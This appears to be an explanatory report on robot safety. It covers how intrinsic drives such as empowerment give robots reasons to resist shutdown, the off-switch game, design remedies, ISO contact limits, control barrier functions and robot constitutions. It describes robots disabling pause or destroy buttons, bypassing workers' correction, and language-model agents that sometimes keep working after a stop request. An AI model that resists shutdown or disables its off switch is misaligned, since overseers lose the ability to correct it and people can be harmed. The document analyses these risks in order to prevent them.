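Suppose the warehouse robot is holding up a heavy shutter while the worker walks underneath. If a colleague hits a switch that cuts power to the robot's motors, the shutter comes down. Salge and Polani object to crude kill switches because of cases like this. A robot that keeps itself running is also available for the next emergency.

Now suppose the robot has mistaken the worker for a pallet and is pushing them towards the edge of the dock. Somebody has to stop it at once, but a robot that values staying operational has a reason to prevent that. It may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because in both it calculates that it should carry on.

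### What a stop costs under each drive

Robot empowerment gives a robot the most direct reason to resist being switched off, because a robot that is off scores zero, like a broken one. Suppose the grid robot is on open floor, where its two-step score is 3.70 bits, and the worker beside it has a 10 per cent chance of pressing its stop button. Its expected score is 0.9 × 3.70, or 3.33 bits. It would regain 0.37 bits by disabling the button, and would do so for a much smaller gain under the greedy rule. If it can escape only into a dead end worth 1.58 bits, it will go there once the chance of a press exceeds about 57 per cent.

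A stop's length matters only if the stop is shorter than the robot's horizon. A robot that looks two steps ahead and expects a one-step pause still has one free action, worth 2.32 bits. If it expects a pause of two steps or more, it has no free actions within its horizon, so it resists a maintenance stop of that length as strongly as being scrapped.

Bodily needs give a robot a less consistent reason to avoid being switched off. If a robot earns reward by reducing its homeostatic drive, being switched off at half charge means losing the reward it could get from recharging. At full charge it has no reward to lose, unless it is also coupled to a partner who needs help.

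A robot driven only by human empowerment or individual power evaluates being stopped solely by what the person would lose, such as access to places behind a shutter that only the robot can lift. It therefore resists being stopped most when people depend on it most. Transfer empowerment counteracts this resistance, because being able to stop a robot is a form of influence over it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts the general arguments that AI systems would resist shutdown when it mattered most. Staying operational helps with almost any goal, but an agent may have other goals, such as respecting people's wishes, that outweigh staying operational. This objection is somewhat persuasive for a robot that combines several drives, but it doesn't apply to a robot that maximises only its own empowerment, because it has no other goal.

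Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found in *ShutdownMod* that language-model agents usually obey requests to stop but sometimes keep working. This is only indirect evidence about the drives, because these agents do not choose actions by computing empowerment or individual power, and the reasons they gave for continuing were mostly unfinished work or doubts about who had sent the request.

### The pause button and the destroy button

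*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* works out how a robot that maximises one person's long-term power would treat two buttons, one that pauses it temporarily and one that destroys it. The robot can enable or disable either button. The person has y bits of power while the robot is working and only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. The robot expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q, regardless of what the robot has been doing.

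Each working button adds 1 bit to the person's power, because the person can choose between two more outcomes. The robot weighs this gain against the y − x bits that the person loses whenever the robot is out of action. For most settings, it disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button on. It disables the pause button too if pausing or destruction is too likely, or if the person would lose too much power. It leaves both on if destruction is very unlikely. When y is 100, x is 90 and the discount is 0.99, the robot allows pausing if p is below about 1 in 11.

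That last figure rests on a slip in the proof. Under the paper's formula for long-term power, with the simplest settings, every bit the person loses doubles the penalty for that step. The proof instead raises the number of bits itself to a power, so that losing ten bits out of a hundred barely matters. With the formula as published, and ignoring the discount, the robot leaves the pause button on if

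(1 − p)/2 + p × 2ᵈ/2 < 1, which means p < 1/(2ᵈ − 1)

where d is y − x. In the proof, the limit is roughly 1/d.

| Power lost during a pause (bits) | Highest p under the proof | Highest p under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |

The general pattern still holds, but a robot that somebody relies on heavily would be far less willing to let them pause it than the paper's example suggests. A loss of ten bits leaves a person with about a thousandth as many reachable goals, which might describe somebody who needs the robot's help to move, eat and communicate.

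The limits for the destroy button are stricter because destruction is permanent. If pauses are rare and the discount is 0.99, the formula implies that the robot would leave the button working only if q is below about 1 in 600 per step when the person would lose 1 bit, and about 1 in 400,000 when they would lose 10 bits. Even a robot whose help adds nothing would disable the button if q were above about 1 in 200, because the model counts being able to pause the robot as part of the person's power, and destroying the robot ends that too.

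Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether such refusals are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's power. Refusing is sometimes reasonable. For example, someone who cannot turn over in bed without a robot would not want a visitor to be able to destroy it by pressing a button.

However, the robot refuses whenever its estimate of people's power goes up, and that estimate may be wrong. A robot with a faulty forward model may wrongly calculate that people are better off with it running, and those people most need the button. The assumption about p and q makes this worse. The robot expects the same chance of a press whether it is holding up a shutter or pushing somebody off a dock, so it learns nothing about its conduct from a press.

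As a precaution, the paper suggests that designers could make the robot plan as though, at every step, it had a small chance of breaking down or of becoming corrupted and working to reduce people's power. This would give the robot a reason to keep people from depending on it, and perhaps to leave them a way to destroy it. The paper does not recalculate the button result with this change.

### A robot that gains by letting people stop it

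Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that does treat a press as information. The robot wants whatever is good for a person but is unsure whether a particular action is. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, who knows this value, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

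Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead.

Suppose the robot could clear some pallets from an aisle. It is 60 per cent confident that this would help, in which case moving them is worth 10. But there is a 40 per cent chance that the worker put the pallets there to close off a damaged floor, in which case moving them is worth −10. The expected value of acting at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits for the worker's decision and the worker always decides correctly, it moves the pallets only when that helps. The expected value of waiting is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0, or 6, so the incentive to wait is 4.

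*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the calculation to any belief the robot might hold and any rate of human error. The table shows this calculation for the pallets.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, worker always right | Wait, worker right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
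| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a robot that leans towards acting should wait for the worker only if the worker's reliability exceeds the robot's confidence. A robot that is 95 per cent confident will bypass a worker who is right 90 per cent of the time. If the benefit stays at 10 but the harm rises from 10 to 100, the same robot waits, because acting is now worth 4.5 and waiting about 8. A robot that is completely certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a worker who is never wrong, and it bypasses anyone who might make a mistake.

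A robot should sometimes keep a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which ought not to offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn against making the robot as unsure as possible about U, the value of its action to the person, since it would then be of little use. They acknowledge that their model makes the person the robot's only source of information about U. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

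The robot's beliefs about people also have to be roughly right. *The Off-Switch Game* assumes they are. But Ryan Carey showed that a robot with mistaken beliefs about a person's values or rationality can still refuse correction, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts.

Even a correct robot may have a reason not to ask when it knows something that the person does not. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely:

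| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, which gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4, or 1. If the assistant runs code for the old system without asking and asks only about code for the new one, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Always asking is worse even though the user and the assistant want the same result and neither makes mistakes. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often. A robot with sensors all over a warehouse often knows things that the worker beside it doesn't.

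In their usual form, these drives do not give a robot the uncertainty about its objective that the off-switch game requires. A robot that maximises empowerment treats its score as the objective itself, and Heitzig and Potham's robot is designed to form no beliefs about what people currently want. Neither has any reason to conclude that its objective was wrong when someone presses the switch. Designers could instead have the robot treat the score as a rough estimate of what is good for people, and lower that estimate when someone presses the switch. The robot would then have something to gain from the off switch, but it would need a model of when and why people press it, which brings back some of the guessing about goals that these drives were meant to avoid.

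### Removing the reason to resist

The simplest remedy is to leave robot empowerment out. This removes the robot's reason to resist a stop that affects nobody else, but also its general reason to protect itself. Some resistance remains. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and a robot likewise can't keep a person's options open if it is switched off.

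Capping the weight on robot empowerment helps only under certain conditions. Suppose a button that stops and restarts the robot gives the worker 1 bit of transfer empowerment, which has a weight of 0.3. The robot has 5 bits of empowerment when running and none when stopped. If its own empowerment has a weight of 0.2, a stop lowers its score by 1 point and keeping the button adds 0.3, so it disables the button once the chance of a press exceeds 30 per cent. With the weight capped at 0.05, a stop lowers the score by only 0.25, so the robot never disables the button.

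An upgrade that raises the robot's empowerment to 10 bits undoes this, because the robot then loses 0.5 from a stop and disables the button when the chance of a press is above 60 per cent. Designers would have to cap the whole term, not just its weight. Even with that cap, the robot could have more reason to disable the button if a stop also reduced the worker's empowerment. If the worker lost 1 bit, weighted at 0.5, the original robot's total loss from a stop would be 0.75, and it would disable the button when the chance of a press was above 40 per cent.

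Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, cited in *The Law of Stop* (2026), argue that the penalty for evading shutdown should be infinitely larger than anything a task can offer. No upgrade could outweigh such a penalty. But designers would have to define evasion narrowly, for instance as tampering with the switch, because nearly every move a robot makes slightly changes how easily somebody could reach the switch. Under a broader definition, a robot that put avoiding evasion above everything else might never move away from the switch.

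Another approach is to make the robot indifferent to being stopped. Designers could give the stopped state the same score that the robot had just before the stop, so the grid robot would still be assigned 3.70 bits and have no reason to run away. It would also have no reason to protect or repair the button. *The Veto Variable* describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. Thorstad discusses a related method that trains agents to have no preference about how long they run. In one grid world, an agent can extend a two-step game to five steps and collect a second coin. The trained agents choose at random between the short game and the long one, and would do so however many coins the long one offered. A protective robot trained this way might fail to recharge before going to help somebody, even if it needed the charge to get there.

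Designers could also keep the robot ignorant of its off switch, one of the remedies Wängberg and colleagues list. The game companion's "trust" assumption worked similarly. A robot whose forward model has no stop button won't plan to avoid one, but it may accidentally park a pallet in front of the button. If it learns from experience, it may also discover that it tends to lose control when someone walks up to the wall where the button is.

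The remaining option is a stop function that the drive cannot affect, such as a separate circuit that overrides the robot's motors regardless of what its software calculates. *The Law of Stop* argues that regulators should require external layers of this kind because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the system. The circuit would need to bring the robot to a safe state, for example by holding the shutter up until the worker is clear, and designers would have to define that state for each kind of task. The robot could also avoid being stopped without touching the circuit, by keeping away from people who carry the remote control or standing between them and the button. Removing or capping robot empowerment would make this less likely. But a separate circuit is the only one of these remedies that still works when the robot has misjudged what its drive requires, provided somebody can reach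 the button.

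## How explicit safety constraints work

An explicit safety constraint applies whatever the robot is trying to do, as a separate stop circuit does. Some constraints are precise enough for a computer to check many times a second, unlike a written rule such as "do no harm". Industrial standards limit how hard a robot may hit somebody. Control barrier functions, a tool from control theory, keep a chosen quantity such as distance from falling below a minimum.

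### Four ways to share a workspace

Industrial robots traditionally worked behind fences. In 2011 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 10218-2, which set basic safety requirements for installing robots in workplaces. In 2016 it added ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share space with people. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list its four modes of operation:

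1. Safety-rated monitored stop: the robot stands still while a person is in its workspace.
2. Hand guiding: a person steers the robot by hand.
3. Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows down as a person approaches and stops before they can touch.
4. Power and force limiting: the robot may bump into somebody, so it moves slowly enough not to hurt them.

If a worker walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres a second and the robot takes half a second to stop, the worker covers 0.8 metres in that time. Under the third mode, the robot must therefore start braking while the gap between them is at least 0.8 metres plus its own stopping distance and a margin for sensor error.

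ISO (2025) moved most of the specification into a new edition of ISO 10218-2, which renames the first two modes "monitored standstill" and "hand-guided control". *EN ISO 10218-2* (CEN, 2025) makes the same text a European standard, and *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the United States has adopted a version too. In the new edition, the rules for calculating separation distances are binding, but the contact limits are in an annex labeled "informative", which means they are guidance.

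The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". According to ISO, only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, its tool, its program, the objects it handles and the machinery around it. The same arm might carry a box of tissues in one factory and a hot metal bolt in another. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the contact limits, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn that people who think of these robots as inherently safe may not control them adequately.

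### From pain to a speed limit

The contact limits are based on the thresholds at which people begin to feel pain. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person first felt pain. Pain usually starts well before injury, so a robot that stays below these thresholds should not injure anybody. ISO/TS 15066 limits the force to 65 newtons on the face, roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 160 newtons on the lower arm.

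A robot cannot measure the force of a collision that has not happened yet, but it can control its speed. Zanella and colleagues derive a speed limit from the force limit by treating the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which stands for the soft tissue:

1. The robot, with an effective mass of m_R, moves at speed v towards a body part of effective mass m_H, which is at rest. The robot's kinetic energy is ½m_R v².
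2. The tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, m_R v/(m_R + m_H). The force on the tissue is greatest at this moment.
3. The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had alone. The difference, ½μv², has gone into the tissue. Here μ is the "reduced mass", m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H).
4. A spring of stiffness k stores F²/2k when the force on it is F, so the tissue can store F_max²/2k before the person feels pain.
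5. The energy in step 3 must not exceed the energy in step 4, which gives

v_max = F_max/√(μk)

The review's example is an arm called the Franka Emika Panda with no tool or load. Its effective mass is 5.545 kilograms under the specification's rule, which takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds any load. For the face, the specification gives an effective mass of 4.4 kilograms and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre. Then

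μ = (5.545 × 4.4)/(5.545 + 4.4) = 2.45 kg

v_max = 65/√(2.45 × 75,000) = 0.15 metres per second

At this speed, about a tenth of walking pace, the collision puts about 0.03 joules into the face, roughly the energy a three-gram coin gains by falling one metre.

The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Body part | Free to recoil? | Force limit (newtons) | Highest speed (metres per second) |
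|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Yes | 65 | 0.15 |
| Face | No | 65 | 0.10 |
| Lower arm | Yes | 320 | 1.32 |
| Lower arm | No | 160 | 0.34 |

The lower arm has two force limits because the specification doubles the limit for impacts shorter than half a second, except on the face and skull. If the person's arm is lying on a table, it cannot recoil, so all the robot's energy can go into the tissue and μ equals the robot's full effective mass.

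For this case, the specification itself uses the lower force limit but still calculates μ as if the arm could recoil, which allows 0.66 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues think this may underestimate the risk. In their spring model, the force on the arm would peak at about 310 newtons, nearly twice the limit.

### What the speed limit depends on

The calculation depends on which body part the robot might hit. A robot that cannot tell has to assume it will hit the face, as most industrial installations do. For contact with a forearm that is free to recoil, this assumption cuts the permitted speed to 9 per cent of what Zanella and colleagues calculate for a robot with full information. Better perception could therefore let the same arm move more than ten times faster in this case without exceeding any limit.

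The permitted speed also depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. The specification's force limits assume a contact area of about one square centimetre. Doubling the area halves the pressure, so the robot may move twice as fast. A screwdriver in the gripper concentrates the force on a smaller area, so the robot must move more slowly. This is another reason to assess the whole application and not just the arm.

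Both effective masses are estimates. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification counts it as 2 kilograms because the upper arm and shoulder move with it. It counts a thigh as 75 kilograms, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull a leg back. The robot's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of the blow, so the rule of counting half the moving mass is often too cautious and sometimes not cautious enough. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller that lowers an arm's effective mass, so that the arm can move faster within the same force limit.

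The formula allows even a one-tonne robot to touch a face at 0.11 metres per second, not much slower than the limit for the 5.5-kilogram arm, because it assumes that the head moves out of the way. If a wall is behind the head, the limit falls to less than one centimetre per second. Even when the head is free to move, Zanella and colleagues point out that a heavy robot has plenty of energy left after the impact and can keep pushing the person. A limit on peak force therefore does not prevent the robot from knocking someone over.

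The pain data are also limited. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, ran a similar test on 40 healthy men in their twenties and found large differences between individuals. Any single threshold will therefore be too high for some people. Han and colleagues nevertheless consider the existing limits too restrictive, and they also measured the most pain each man could bear, as a possible basis for looser limits. Neither study included children or people in poor health. The specification states that its limits rest on a small amount of data and may change.

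Finally, the model describes a single brief collision along a straight line and treats tissue as a perfect spring. It is little help in assessing injuries that develop slowly, such as a shoulder strain from carrying panels with a robot all day.

### A filter between the plan and the motors

Control barrier functions start from a quantity h that must never become negative. If a robot has to stay at least one metre from a person, h can be the distance between them, d, minus one metre:

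h = d − 1

It would not be enough to check that h is still positive. A robot 1.01 metres away at full speed would pass the check and then be unable to stop in time. The method therefore also limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −c × h

where c is a positive number that the designers choose. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate of fall approaches zero too, so h never crosses it.

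Suppose the person is standing still and the robot is driving straight at them at speed v. Then h falls at rate v, and the condition becomes v ≤ c(d − 1). The table shows what happens if c is 1 per second and the robot plans to drive at 1.5 metres per second.

| Distance (metres) | Highest permitted speed (metres per second) | Actual speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
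| 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A "safety filter" applies the condition. It receives the planned action and returns the permitted action closest to it:

minimise ‖action − planned action‖², subject to the condition on h

If the plan already satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it. For example, a robot 1.5 metres from the person might plan to move towards them at 1.2 metres per second and sideways at 0.9. The filter would reduce the approach speed to 0.5 and keep the sideways speed, so the robot would veer past instead of stopping. Engineers also use such filters to enforce the collision speed limit.

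The choice of c depends on how hard the robot can brake. With c at 1, the robot in the table never has to slow down by more than 1.5 metres per second each second. With c at 5, it could stay at full speed until 1.3 metres from the person, but it would then have to brake five times as hard, which a loaded robot might not manage. For this reason, h counts as a control barrier function only if the robot always has an available action that satisfies the condition.

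A moving person makes this harder. If the worker walks towards the robot at 1 metre per second, h also falls at that rate, so at a distance of 1.5 metres the robot has to back away at 0.5 metres per second. A robot that expected the worker to stand still would instead drive forwards at 0.5 metres per second.

### Allowing for people who move unpredictably

One solution is to add a margin based on how wrong the robot's predictions have been in the past. Designers can set this margin with conformal prediction, which doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or any other particular shape. Suppose they have 99 recorded predictions of where a person would be a second later. They sort the errors by size and take the 95th smallest as the margin. The next error will then fall within the margin at least 95 per cent of the time.

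*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) states that this guarantee requires the new case to be "exchangeable" with the recorded ones, which roughly means that it could just as well have been one of them. Margins based on data from a quiet afternoon therefore don't carry over to a fire drill. Even in an ordinary encounter, each moment depends on the one before and on what the robot has just done, so the data are not exchangeable.

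Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, combined barrier functions with a variant that gives more weight to later moments in an encounter. It controls the average amount by which errors exceed the margin, rather than how often they do:

1. Simulate many encounters between the robot and people. At each step, let B be the rate of change of h plus c × h, so that the barrier condition holds when B is at least zero. Record both the true B and the robot's prediction of it.
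2. For a possible margin λ, calculate how far each prediction error exceeds λ, counting smaller errors as zero.
3. Choose the smallest λ for which the weighted average of these excesses, plus a correction for the limited amount of data, is at most 0.01.
4. Train a small neural network to estimate the right λ from the current situation.
5. While the robot is running, have the filter require a predicted B of at least λ instead of zero.

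In the example with a stationary worker two metres away, the predicted B is 1 − v. A margin of 0.4 would lower the robot's top speed from 1.0 to 0.6 metres per second.

Gonzales and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In 100 head-on encounters, a person passed the robot on the left or right at random. In 500 crowd runs, people moved according to a model trained on recordings of real pedestrians.

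| Filter | Head-on: collided | Head-on: reached goal | Crowd: collided | Crowd: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin adapted to the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

The adaptive margin prevented more than nine in ten of the crowd collisions, but more trips went unfinished. The fixed margin made the robot so cautious that it rarely reached its destination. Even with the adaptive margin, the rate of safety violations in the crowd was 53.2 per cent, though most violations did not involve a collision. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that they missed their target of 99 per cent safety and attribute this to errors in the network that estimates the margin.

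Another possible reason is that the published steps for running the filter omit a margin that the proof requires. This margin is added to λ and equals the risk target divided by the accepted probability of failure. With a target of 0.01 and an accepted failure probability of 1 per cent, the margin is 1, which would keep the robot in the example at least two metres from the worker instead of one. The paper also pairs its target with a failure probability of 0.99, for which the theorem guarantees only a 1 per cent chance of safety.

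The theorem also covers only the next time step, a tenth of a second. If each step independently had a 99 per cent chance of being safe, all 80 steps of an eight-second encounter would be safe only about 45 per cent of the time.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, offer a guarantee for the long run instead. Their robot makes a plan and then checks it against margins that it keeps updating from its own prediction errors. If the plan fails the check, the robot tries alternatives such as slowing down or turning while it brakes. If they all fail, it brakes anyway. Over a long enough run,

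share of steps too close to somebody ≤ target error rate + share of steps with a missed pedestrian + share of steps with no certified action

Suppose the target is 5 per cent, the robot fails to track somebody in 3 per cent of steps, and no action passes the check in another 4 per cent. The guarantee then allows the robot to be too close in up to 12 per cent of steps. This is weaker than "95 per cent safe", but an operator can see which figures to watch.

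In simulated crowds of up to 12 people, the robot reached its goal in at least 80 per cent of trials and collided in at most 10 per cent. These figures are rough, because Guo and colleagues ran only ten trials per setting, and a separate test with eight people produced collisions in 20 per cent. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot. They acknowledge that their margins ignore sensor noise, so if the robot slightly misjudges a person's position, that person can be closer than the calculation allows.

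### What a guarantee covers

A control barrier function comes with a proof that if h starts at zero or above and the robot only takes permitted actions, h will never become negative. The proof applies to a model of the robot, so if the floor is oily and the brakes take twice as long as the model predicts, the real robot can enter the one-metre zone even though every command was permitted. The function also needs a value for d, which the robot doesn't have if it hasn't detected the worker behind a stack of pallets.

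Even with a perfect model and perfect sensors, the proof covers only the hazard expressed as h. Suppose the worker on the loading dock walks backwards from two metres away to four, towards the edge. Then h rises from 1 to 3, so by this measure the worker is getting safer. A second function for the worker's distance from the edge would help only if the robot could affect that distance.

Standards have the same limitation on a larger scale. ISO says it cannot list every significant hazard because robot applications vary so much. ISO 10218-2 covers intended use and misuse the installer could reasonably foresee. It does not apply to healthcare, machines that lift people, or service robots in places open to the public. It covers warehouses as industrial workplaces, but excludes hazards from the movement of a robot's mobile base. The contact limits would therefore apply to an arm on the warehouse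 robot, while the danger from its wheels would fall under other standards.

Zanella and colleagues remark that a robot could comply with the standards simply by staying switched off. Its speed would be zero, below every limit, and its distance from a stationary person would not change. (A person could still get hurt by walking face first into the parked arm, at about ten times the speed limit for the face.) Such constraints only rule out actions, so the reason to move has to come from a task or a drive.

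## Drives and constraints compared in the same situations

Engineers could give the warehouse robot either limits on force and distance or a drive to preserve human empowerment. Which protects the worker better depends mostly on whether the danger comes from the robot or from something else.

### An arm beside a worker

The robot's arm is packing boxes while a worker reaches across the table. The robot is the danger here, and a force limit suits the case well. If the worker's face might come within reach, the unloaded arm from the earlier example must stay below 0.15 metres per second. Engineers need to know the arm's effective mass, the shape of its tool and which body parts it could hit, but they don't have to predict what the worker will do. A distance limit needs even less information, but it would stop the arm whenever the worker reached across.

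Human empowerment also gives the robot a reason to keep its arm clear, because an arm in the way reduces the number of places the worker can reach. But the drive doesn't count a blow that hurts without limiting the worker's reach, and it can favour speed even at the risk of a serious injury. Suppose the worker can normally reach 13 places but only 11 while the arm is crossing the table, a loss of 0.24 bits. A slow sweep takes four seconds and a fast one takes one. If the robot adds up the worker's score every second for ten seconds, the fast sweep scores 0.72 bits more because the arm is out of the way sooner, while a disabling injury at the start would reduce the total by 37 bits. The robot therefore chooses the fast sweep if the risk of such an injury is below about 2 per cent. At that risk, an arm that made 500 fast sweeps a day would disable somebody about ten times a day. Even this calculation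 requires a model of the worker's body and of what a blow does to it.

### A person walking towards a hazard

When the worker is walking backwards towards the edge of the loading dock, the robot is no longer the danger, and limits on the robot can hinder a rescue. A one-metre distance rule keeps the robot out of the gap between the worker and the edge. A force limit allows contact, but only at low speed. If the worker is two seconds from the edge and the robot has to stay below 0.15 metres per second, it can move only 30 centimetres before the worker falls.

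Human empowerment gives the robot a reason to block the worker's path, as in the earlier grid example. The robot has to detect the worker and the edge, model what a fall does to a person, and predict where the worker is going. The prediction is probably the hardest part. If the worker was about to stop anyway, a robot that rushes in behind them might trip them, and then the distance rule would have been better.

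### A danger that nobody listed

Now suppose a stack of pallets has started to lean over an aisle. The force and distance limits still apply, but a robot can obey them and keep driving past the stack. A robot with the human-empowerment drive has a reason to prop up the stack or block the aisle, provided its forward model predicts the collapse within the horizon. Designers have to give the robot enough physics to make that prediction, but they don't have to list leaning pallets as a hazard.

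Robots that run on language models have a similar difficulty with unlisted dangers. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) explains that most of their safeguards detect and block unsafe actions, which also aborts the task. This works poorly when the instruction is harmless but a danger develops along the way, such as a towel sliding onto the stove while a robot wipes the counter. The benchmark IS-Bench tests 161 household scenarios of this kind, containing 388 risks. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), the 2025 results showed that agents lacked awareness of such risks. Prompting them to reason about safety helped, but they then completed fewer tasks.

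The table compares the two approaches across all three cases.

| | Force or distance limit | Human empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Design effort | New assessment for each tool, task and workspace | One formula, plus a model of people and their surroundings |
| Guarantee | Yes, if the sensors and the model of the robot are right | None against injury |
| Response to new dangers | Only if the robot's own movement is the danger | Yes, if the robot predicts a loss of options in time |
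| Duty to act | No | Yes, whenever acting raises the person's score |
| Computing cost | Low | High, and grows quickly with the horizon |
| Ease of audit | An inspector can measure force, speed and distance | An inspector has to check the forward model too |

### A robot that simulates consequences

A duty to act doesn't require an intrinsic drive. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a robot an explicit rule for rescuing people. Its "consequence engine" simulates each move the robot could make and gives the result a danger score, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. In their example, a robot and a person are both heading for a hole:

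| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

The robot picks the move that is least dangerous for the person. If every move is equally safe for the person, it picks one that is safe for itself. Here it goes right and bumps into the person at low speed, because the alternative is a fall.

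Winfield and colleagues tested the rule on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, with a second e-puck playing the person. The second robot could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 centimetres wide, and drove straight towards it. Every half-second, the first robot's engine simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible moves. The first robot rescued the second in every run by driving into its path, which triggered the second robot's collision avoidance. A person who did not notice the robot, or who stepped round it towards the hole, would have been harder to save.

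The team then added a third e-puck, so that two "people" were in danger at once. In the 33 runs reported in Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the robot rescued one person in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14, even though it always had time to save at least one. In the failed runs, it started towards one, detected the danger to the other, turned, and lost too much time. Winfield calls this dithering. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) adds that the robot itself never fell into the hole.

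Winfield had deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. A reader commented that robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* settle exact ties at random and then stick to their choice. Human empowerment would not remove the problem, because a robot that maximises the sum of two people's scores by the greedy rule also recalculates from scratch at every step, so it could switch back and forth in the same way.

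This robot differs from one driven by empowerment mainly in where its danger scores come from. Its designers chose them, giving a fall 10 and a bump 4. They could also have given a painful burn 3, a harm that empowerment would miss, but only if they had thought of burns. The team also told the robot where the hole was, an external camera system tracked everybody, and a laptop ran the simulations. The robot's model of the world was fixed in advance, so it could not have responded to a new hazard.

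The explicit rule takes much less computation because the engine predicts the person's behaviour only once for each robot move. To compute human empowerment, it would have to simulate everything the person might do. With only five actions and three steps, that is 125 sequences for each of the 30 moves. On the same equipment, this would take about a minute instead of half a second, by which time the person would have fallen into the hole.

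In 2018, Vanderelst and Winfield added a similar engine to a humanoid robot as an extra layer over its ordinary controller. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concludes that the engine determined only what the robot should not do. But the review also says the engine could interrupt the robot's plan and create new goals, which goes further than a safety filter. Winfield and Vanderelst note in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* that their method relies on internal simulations rather than on verifying logical statements. An inspector can therefore read the rule quickly but would also have to test the simulator.

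### Written rules for robots

Sermanet and colleagues recall that when roboticists were asked in 2009 about building in Asimov's laws, they answered, "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have since made it possible to give robots rules in English. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of the model's prompt so the model can check each instruction against it. In one example, the model rejects an order to leave a kitchen with the stove on, cites the rule the order breaks, and suggests turning off the stove first.

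Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated such rules automatically. They had a model propose a dangerous change to photographs of ordinary homes and offices, such as a small child standing next to the robot. An image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones. The team also generated scenarios from hospital injury reports.

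These scenarios form the ASIMOV benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with people about whether an instruction is undesirable. The best generated constitution reached 84.3 per cent, higher than constitutions written by people or no constitution at all. It still disagreed with human judgement on about one answer in six. Automatically revising the rules to add nuance raised one constitution's score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. A long, detailed constitution is more robust to tampering with the model than a short, general one, which depends on the model already tending to behave well.

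A second version of the benchmark tests whether models can apply safety knowledge to a scene and a particular robot body. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested the leading models of September 2025. The models did best on written descriptions taken from emergency-room records, such as one of a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The top three models picked the most likely injury from a list correctly 92.3 per cent of the time on average. The best score for judging whether an action was safe was only 74 per cent. All the model families recognised risks less accurately in videos than in text.

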